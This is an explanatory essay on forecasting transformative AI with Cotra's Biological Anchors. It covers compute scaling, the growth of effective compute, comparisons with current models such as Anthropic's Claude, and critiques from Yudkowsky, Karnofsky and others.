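If a model has a tenth of the running compute and the ratio of FLOP to parameters stays the same, it also has a tenth of the parameters. Each second of training then takes a tenth as many FLOP. The model also needs fewer examples, by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Training compute therefore falls by a factor of about 63. In general:

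training compute ∝ F × F^0.8 = F^1.8

Cotra rounds this up when she writes that changing the model's running compute by one order of magnitude changes its training compute by about two.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the tasks that matter need a model of 1e13 FLOP/s instead of 1e16. The model shrinks by three orders of magnitude, so training compute falls by 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250,000. At the medium horizon, it falls from 3e34 to 1.2e29 FLOP.

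This works only if the number of parameters falls along with the running compute. A mixture of experts can use less compute while keeping all its parameters. By Cotra's formula, it would still need as many examples, so training compute would fall by only three orders of magnitude. The brain may work in a similar way. Erdil points out that a network with 1e14 connections but so little training compute must be very sparse, using only a few of its connections at a time. He thinks this could explain much of the brain's advantage over AI. A forecaster who expects engineers to reproduce this sparsity should use an exponent closer to 1 than to 1.8. If data had to grow in proportion to parameters, the exponent would be 2, and the saving would be six orders of magnitude.

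### How the other anchors respond

Cotra's lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 1e24 FLOP, the middle of Erdil's range. The total is proportional to the brain's estimated FLOP/s.

Cotra doesn't expect 1e24 FLOP to be enough, so she raises the figure a thousandfold. One reason is that AI systems learn from much more experience than people do. She calculates that the language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's Dota program on about 200 lifetimes of play, and the StarCraft program on about 10,000. Another reason is that artefacts seem to compare worse with nature on the cost of making them than on the energy they use, by three to five orders of magnitude, and training resembles manufacturing. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, for example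 about faces and solid objects, that a machine would have to learn.

She calls the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. Her examples suggest that the number should depend on the task, since the StarCraft program needed 100 times as many lifetimes as GPT-3. But it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the task rather than the training method, because GPT-3 learned by predicting human-written text, while the StarCraft program learned largely by playing.

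The genome anchor keeps the running compute of 1e16 FLOP/s but sets the parameter count at 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The parameter count doesn't change with the brain's FLOP/s, so training compute is proportional to the model's running compute.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 1e4 FLOP/s. Over 1e16 seconds, this comes to 1e41 FLOP. Choosing reading instead of seeing as the human task doesn't change the estimate for the worms, but assigning more FLOP to each spike at a synapse does, because worms have synapses too. This is why Cotra says the brain's FLOP/s feature in every anchor, if only indirectly. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor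 in the Biological Anchors Report*, review criticisms of this anchor and try an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

| Anchor | Cotra's median, in FLOP | Weight | Fall in training compute if the task needs a tenth of the running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 10 times |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 63 times |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 63 times |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 63 times |
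| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | Little or none |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is about right. Ho's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon. The remaining 10% is her probability that training would take more compute than evolution did.

The choice of task therefore affects the whole forecast less than it affects the neural-network anchors alone. A tenfold reduction in running compute lowers training compute by about 1.3 orders of magnitude when averaged over all the weights, compared with 1.8 for those anchors, and a fifth of the probability hardly moves.

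### Converting compute into years

The next step is to find the year when a developer could afford the training run. In 2020, a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that this amount would double about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with the cost then doubling every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she spent little time on these trends compared with the training requirement.

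On these assumptions, a developer spending $1 billion in 2025 would get 4e17 FLOP per dollar, and algorithms would be four times as efficient as in 2020. The effective compute would be 1e9 × 4e17 × 4, or 1.6e27 FLOP. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending would then together multiply it by about 2.5 a year, so it would reach the medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 FLOP in about 2044. If the model needed only 1e13 FLOP/s, the requirement would be 1.2e29 FLOP, and a developer could afford it in about 2030.

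This simple version leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and on algorithmic progress, which would delay the later date more than the earlier one. With the limits and all the anchors included, her calculation gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

For any two tasks, the gap in dates depends on the gap in training compute and on how fast effective compute grows:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(annual growth factor)

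Forecasters expected growth closer to 3.6-fold a year, but actual growth was closer to 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2025 check by John Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the growth. The table gives the delay for a difference of 5.4 orders of magnitude at both rates and at three slower ones calculated from Cotra's assumptions.

| Annual growth in effective compute | What it represents | Delay, in years |
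|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | Fast growth | 5.2 |
| 3.6-fold | Slower growth | 9.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 14 |
| 1.8-fold | The same, but spending grows only 3% a year | 21 |
| 1.36-fold | The same, but chips also stop getting cheaper | 40 |

The 250,000-fold difference in training compute between a model of 1e13 FLOP/s and one of 1e16 thus moves the date by 5 to 10 years if growth in compute stays fast, but by decades if it slows sharply. Spending cannot keep growing much faster than the economy, because training runs would eventually cost more than anyone could pay. The choice of task therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects growth in compute to slow soon, especially if the more demanding task would become affordable only after the slowdown.

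Cotra's forecast is fairly robust to changes in these trends. Astral Codex Ten tried a lower limit on spending, slower economic growth and a slower fall in chip prices, but also faster progress in algorithms and more weight on the lifetime anchor. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065. The last two changes make the date earlier, so the first three alone would have delayed it more.

Forecasters can also check low estimates against what developers could already have afforded. At the short horizon, a model of 1e13 FLOP/s would need only about 1.2e26 FLOP to train, which a developer could have afforded before 2025 on Cotra's assumptions. If that were enough for transformative AI, she would expect some company to have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, the amount used to train the StarCraft program in 2019, and reduced the probability of those between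 1e23 and 1e27. A forecaster who gets a very low figure from an easy task has to explain why AI has not already transformed the economy. The most likely explanation is that the economy also depends on harder tasks.

### Long tasks can cancel the saving

Changing the task can also change the horizon length, sometimes in the opposite direction from the compute needed to run the model. Suppose vision needs a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s and has a short horizon, while research needs one that runs at only 1e13 FLOP/s but has a long horizon. Training the vision model takes 3e31 FLOP, and training the research model takes 3e37 ÷ 250,000, or about 1.2e32 FLOP. The research model therefore takes four times as much compute to train, even though it takes a thousandth as much to run.

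Cotra thought that models with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of valuable work. Her examples include customer service calls, routine coding and factory jobs such as tying knots. These tasks divide into brief, repetitive pieces, and a developer can quickly tell whether the model did each piece well. She expected AI that transforms the economy to also need the ability to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection may have developed that ability by acting on whole lives, with one result per generation, so training a machine to have it could require horizons of months or years.

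There are several ways to train a model for long projects without waiting for the result of each one. A person can approve good steps along the way, or the model can learn from examples of how experts work. Skills that a model learns on short problems may also carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. OpenAI's Dota program learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre overall strategy.

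Cotra shows how much the choice of task matters with a model in which a fraction q of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so training compute differs by a factor of about 150,000. That is nearly as much as it changes when running compute falls from 1e16 to 1e13 FLOP/s. Forecasters cannot determine the right value of q from biological measurements of the brain's FLOP/s.

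Compute might not be the main limit for long tasks. Cotra expects that a model would have to run thousands of times faster than real time to finish training with a long horizon. That could work for proving theorems or playing simulated games, but not for tasks that require waiting for physical processes, such as a chemical reaction or concrete setting. If AI has to learn such tasks through complete attempts, a forecast based only on FLOP will give too early a date.

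### How far the dates move for different tasks

The table puts estimates from perception and programming into Cotra's formula with the medium horizon. For perception, it uses the lowest and highest whole-brain estimates, excluding those from networks that imitate retinal cells, and multiplies them by ten as Cotra does. The programming estimate of 6e13 FLOP/s is already a measure of machine compute, so it needs no adjustment from brain to model.

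| Basis for the estimate | Model's running compute, in FLOP/s | Training compute, in FLOP | Shift at 3.6-fold growth | Shift at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, lowest | 1e13 | 1e29 | 9.7 years earlier | 5.2 years earlier |
| Hour-long software problem | 6e13 | 3e30 | 7.2 years earlier | 3.9 years earlier |
| Cotra's central estimate | 1e16 | 3e34 | None | None |
| Perception, highest | 1e19 | 8e39 | 9.7 years later | 5.2 years later |

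Choosing the right kind of task matters less to the forecast date than measuring the compute for that task well. Choosing programming instead of Cotra's brain-based figure brings the date forward by about four to seven years. But two forecasters who both use perception could disagree by 10 to 19 years, depending on which study they chose and what share of the brain they assumed. The programming estimate itself ranges from 6e11 to 6e15 FLOP/s, which corresponds to a difference of about 7 to 13 years.

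A developer can also look up the training compute for the software problem, because models that solve such problems already exist. The formula is more useful for work that no machine can do yet. At the same growth rates, Davidson's gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all comes to about four to seven years.

### Cannell's comparison of brain regions and networks

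Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a different method in 2022. He compares trained networks with the brain regions that do the same job, and measures both by training compute instead of running compute. He predicts that a brain region and a network with similar training compute will have similar abilities if both learn efficiently.

Cannell estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of about 1e16 FLOP/s, or about 1e25 FLOP by the age of 30. The regions that handle language make up about a tenth of the brain, so they account for about 1e24 FLOP of that. GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP to train, and Chinchilla, a later language model from DeepMind, took 6e23. Cannell considers these models broadly comparable to the brain's language regions, partly because several studies found that the models and those regions represent sentences in similar ways.

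For vision, he estimates that an owl monkey's visual cortex performs about 1e21 FLOP by adulthood. He thinks an image model that OpenAI trained with about the same amount of compute is better at vision than the monkey but worse than a person.

This method is similar to Cotra's lifetime anchor, but without the thousandfold increase. If the networks match the brain regions, AI can learn roughly as efficiently as the brain, and 1e25 FLOP might be enough for human-level AI. That is three orders of magnitude below Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, which makes the forecast date about three to five years earlier at the growth rates above. It is 9.5 orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon estimate, which makes the date 9 to 17 years earlier. Cannell predicted that AI would match the human brain between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

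Cannell's method has the advantage of not requiring one task to represent the whole brain. If the brain learns old skills much more efficiently than new ones, a network should need far more training compute than the matching brain region for vision, and far less for language. His comparisons don't show such a gap, since the network and the brain region are within about a factor of three of each other in both cases.

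But the match depends heavily on how he counts the brain's operations. He estimates that synapses perform about 1e14 operations a second, then multiplies this by 100 because an artificial network would perform many operations that a brain can skip. Without that factor, the language regions would perform 1e22 FLOP by the age of 30, and GPT-3 would have used 30 times as much. Removing the factor would affect vision equally, so it wouldn't create a difference between old and new skills, but it would weaken the case that AI already learns as efficiently as the brain.

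It is also hard to say when a network and a brain region do the same job. Cannell acknowledges that the language models of 2022 had poor long-term memory and reasoning, but he attributes those abilities to other parts of the brain. That may be correct, but it makes it easier for a network to count as a match, because people use memory and reasoning whenever they hold a conversation. He doesn't match any network to the regions that plan a research project or control a hand, and the efficiency rule and the economic rule are most likely to give different results for those abilities.

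## How brain-based forecasts compare with what happened

Moravec's dates for hardware have held up well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the brain's processing power in the 2020s. He estimated that power at 1e14 calculations a second by scaling up from the retina. In 2020, a V100 chip could do about that many FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the same speed will cost $1,000 by about 2028.

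The success of Moravec's forecast is mainly evidence about chip prices. Estimates of the brain's compute based on seeing and hearing ran from 1e12 to nearly 1e18 FLOP/s. On the same price trend, a $1,000 machine with 1e12 FLOP/s would have arrived in about 2012, and one with 1e18 FLOP/s would arrive in about 2062. Moravec's date depends on which estimate he chose from that range, and nothing since has shown that 1e14 FLOP/s is right for a brain.

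Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec had used 1e13. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Computers met the 2010 projection in 2008, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, treats the projection as a failed forecast of human-level AI by 2010, although the passage in the book is about hardware. Bio Anchors offers one explanation for why human-level AI did not arrive, which is that Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind but left out the much larger amount needed to train one.

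### Cotra's forecast dates

Bio Anchors gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten revisited the forecast in 2026, put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and guessed that Cotra's own date had moved earlier again.

Cotra's later forecasts about software also changed quickly. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November result of up to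 27 hours is closer to her January forecast, but METR used a new, harder set of tasks, so the result doesn't show which guess was better.

Forecasts that weren't based on the brain gave similar dates in the early 2020s. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, although its users could have read Bio Anchors. A survey of 352 AI experts, done before Cotra's report, gave a median of 2062 for AI that outperforms people at every task. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of recent progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. So predicting dates that are too late is weak evidence against brain-based methods in particular.

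Nobody can say yet that Cotra's 2052 forecast was wrong, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. But forecasters can check its assumptions about how fast compute would grow and algorithms would improve.

### What Crox's report card found

In 2025, John Crox compared the forecasts of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020 and its projections for the next few. Davidson's model had updated Bio Anchors and moved its median about ten years earlier, to 2043. The table gives the annual growth factors that Astral Codex Ten reports, except for the expected growth in physical compute, which is calculated by dividing one of the other two expected figures by the other.

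| | Expected | Crox's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in a training run | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Physical compute alone grew as fast as Cotra and Davidson had expected compute and algorithms to grow combined. They came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they didn't account for longer training runs. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of their underestimate, measured in orders of magnitude.

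With the higher growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 without any change to its brain-based compute requirement.

The error was hard to see in advance because the forecast had seemed robust. When Astral Codex Ten tested it in 2022, the fastest algorithmic progress it tried halved the compute requirement every 18 months. A threefold gain each year halves the requirement every seven and a half months. The critic Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the error, arguing that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He mentioned algorithmic progress as an example, though his main complaint was about the price of chips.

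### The task behind the growth rate

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, the part of her model she had studied least, was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train an image classifier to match the performance of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute, so the amount needed had halved every 16 months.

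The choice of task affected the forecast date through the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, where few people were looking for its influence. Cotra started with the rate of progress in image recognition, then slowed it to a halving of the compute required every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a simple image test, whereas a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

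According to Astral Codex Ten, the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Researchers had already found most of the savings there, while many remained to be found at the frontier.

Chess shows how much the chosen standard of play matters, even within one task. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano described tests of old and new chess engines. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. The reduction in compute is far larger at the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach that standard with any amount of compute.

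This problem has more to do with how difficult a task is than with how long ago the ability evolved. A forecaster who had measured progress on an equally easy language task might have made the same mistake.

More recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Small differences in the annual rate compound into very large differences in total efficiency gains over the six years since Bio Anchors.

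| Source of the rate | Annual gain | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 23 times |
| Crox's report card | 3 times | 730 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 47,000 times |

### How much a different task would have changed

A forecaster could also have reached 2030 by keeping Cotra's growth rates and medium horizon but choosing a task that needs only 1e13 FLOP/s. We therefore can't tell from the date alone which number was wrong, but we can find out by comparing Cotra's growth rates with those measured since.

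The next table compares the two changes. It starts from the 3e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, assumes constant growth, and uses the medium-horizon training requirements from earlier.

| Basis for the requirement | Training compute, in FLOP | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, lowest | 1e29 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Hour-long software problem | 3e30 | 2033 | 2027 |
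| Cotra's central estimate | 3e34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Perception, highest | 8e39 | 2050 | 2036 |

Correcting the growth rate in Cotra's central estimate moves the date by nine years. Replacing her figure with the software estimate moves it by seven years at the slow growth rate she expected, but by only four at the faster actual rate. So the choice of task could have explained a good part of the forecast's error if growth had been that slow. With both changes, the date would be about 2027.

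It is too early to reject the 2027 date, but faster growth makes the lowest estimates even harder to defend, because at that rate developers would have passed the short-horizon requirement for a model of 1e13 FLOP/s by about 2023.

### Today's training runs in 2020 terms

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these estimates had generally been too high for its Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

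Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to use about 4e26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a quarter of that physical compute, yet they were far more capable than expected from her forecast.

Comparing them with her anchors requires multiplying the 1e26 by six years of algorithmic gains, which gives about 7e28 FLOP if the gains are threefold a year and about 5e30 if they are sixfold.

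| Anchor | Cotra's median, in FLOP | Compared with 7e28 | Compared with 5e30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | Passed, by 7 times | Passed, by 500 times |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 140 times higher | 2 times higher |
| Genome | 3e33 | 40,000 times higher | 600 times higher |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 400,000 times higher | 6,000 times higher |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1 billion times higher | 20 million times higher |
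| Evolution | 1e41 | 1 trillion times higher | 20 billion times higher |

Under either conversion, the best models exceed the lifetime anchor but fall short of all the others. At 10.7-fold growth, developers would reach the medium-horizon anchor in four to six years.

The lifetime anchor now looks too low, since developers have passed it without transforming the economy. Cotra started from 1e24 FLOP before increasing it a thousandfold, and that starting figure can be compared more directly with today's models because it needs no conversion to 2020 algorithms. Training these models can take up to 100 times that much compute, yet they still fall short of people at many tasks. They also do things that no person can, so a single ratio between brain and machine is hard to interpret.

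### Why the conversion is loose

The 1e26 figure is an upper limit for most models. The forum user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that it includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, a model's initial training on text. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and works through a case in which one used 3e26. That would triple both converted figures, and the higher one would then exceed the short-horizon anchor too.

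The rates of progress are a bigger problem, because an algorithm can help large training runs much more than small ones, so its measured gain depends on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves only about 10% at 1e20 FLOP but makes a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. Nobody has spent 5e30 FLOP training a model with 2020 algorithms, so we don't know whether it would match a current one.

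Some of current models' ability also comes from compute that Bio Anchors doesn't count. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses compute when the model runs instead of during training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of the best score on its index of many benchmarks nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and reinforcement learning became more heavily used. A measure based only on training compute and test scores will count the benefit of longer thinking as better algorithms.

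Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Pretraining loss therefore misses some of the skills that matter most for a forecast about economic work.

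The rate of algorithmic progress may also differ between tasks. Ho and colleagues describe each model's ability with one number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than the researchers' method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills. If algorithms for code have improved faster than algorithms for handling objects, 1e26 FLOP today could be equivalent to 5e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms for programming, but to much less for plumbing. Using one conversion for both would hide the difference that makes the choice of task matter.

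### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Astral Codex Ten summarises, that no choice of anchor would help. He compares computation with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know neurons and chips use energy in very different ways. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and argues that forecasters feel able to compare the computation of brains and computers only because they don't understand how either uses it.

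In the terms used earlier, he is saying that nobody knows k ÷ b, the program's waste divided by the brain's, and the efficiency rule limits only b.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if power use were related to AI's abilities in the way compute is. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, approach the brain's power use just as it began to succeed at vision and speech recognition, and show roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's power use. There would also have to be no better measure available. He wanted Bio Anchors to be one tool for thinking about the question and didn't treat its output as his own forecast.

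Karnofsky's examples, vision and speech, are the skills that the efficiency rule favours. Machines can do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's compute, so an arithmetic example would not have shown the coincidence he relies on. His reply is therefore a reasonable defence of anchors based on perception, but a much weaker defence of brain anchors for all cognitive work.

Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, suggested a more modest use for the brain's compute, as an upper limit on what machines need for each task. The argument assumes that researchers generally find good algorithms soon after the compute for them becomes available. Machines should then match the brain with about the same compute if its method for a task is the best there is, and with less if its method is poor. How far below the limit machines can succeed depends on the task. The argument relies heavily on that assumption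 about researchers, though, and it applies more naturally to the compute for running a model than for training one.

Yudkowsky also objected that AI would come from new methods, not from faster versions of the methods of 2020. He wrote that if algorithms improved as smoothly as Bio Anchors assumed, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He thought this was absurd. Karnofsky agreed that new approaches were possible but didn't think anyone should confidently expect one to dominate by 2040, since neural networks had been a leading approach for so long.

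In its 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten mostly sides with Cotra, because progress has been fairly smooth and measurable and the reasoning models of 2024 seem too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. But the review credits Yudkowsky with the right conclusion about dates. He had argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone found a better method, and the first now looks likely.

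That verdict may be slightly unfair to Yudkowsky. Over six years, algorithms improved between 140 and 9,000 times more than Cotra assumed. Whether to call that a new method or a long series of improvements to an old one is partly a matter of terminology. The smooth trend in effective compute also rests on the assumption that 2020 methods could do what current ones do, given enough FLOP. Yudkowsky meant his Go example to discredit that kind of claim.

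He was less successful with Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always place human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 median fit the rule at 32 years ahead, but her 2022 median was only 18 years ahead.

### What the record can show about the task

For software, forecasters can now check the compute requirement directly. The medium-horizon figure of 3e30 FLOP for an hour-long problem falls within the range of 7e28 to 5e30 FLOP for current models, which can often solve such problems. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because the 3e30 figure depends on a guessed model size, the range spans a factor of 64, and assuming a short horizon would have given 3e27 FLOP.

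Cotra's central estimate of the compute required, 3e34 FLOP, is at least 6,000 times what these models took, so it would have been a poor guide to when AI could write software. She didn't offer it for that purpose, and the record fits her view that short-horizon models could take over routine coding first.

The record is less clear about horizon length. Astral Codex Ten considers the seconds-based anchor ruled out because AI has already mastered tasks that take people seconds, and doubts that horizons of years will be necessary. But METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length describes how it learns. A model trained mostly on short examples might still manage a long task. Under the short-horizon anchor, about 1e31 FLOP of such training would be enough, and most current models haven't reached that on either conversion.

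Cotra herself now gives a reason to doubt the long-horizon anchor. She observes that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. Most large software projects can be split into pieces that take a few weeks, so an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on a project of almost any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a project well can itself take months.

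Robots can't yet do surgery or plumbing, so there is no training run for either job to compare with the brain-based anchors. The training compute required could be close to that of today's models or thousands of times higher.

Some forecasters no longer use the brain to set the compute requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding from how long a task AI can do (its time horizon), how much it speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns. This applies the economic rule to one kind of work. The approach has weaknesses too, since they say it is unclear what time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite one would.

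In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, the following years will provide a much better test of which task should set the compute requirement. Rapid change across the economy soon afterwards would favour basing the requirement on research. If construction, medicine and manufacturing instead continue at their old pace until robots improve, forecasters should have included physical work.
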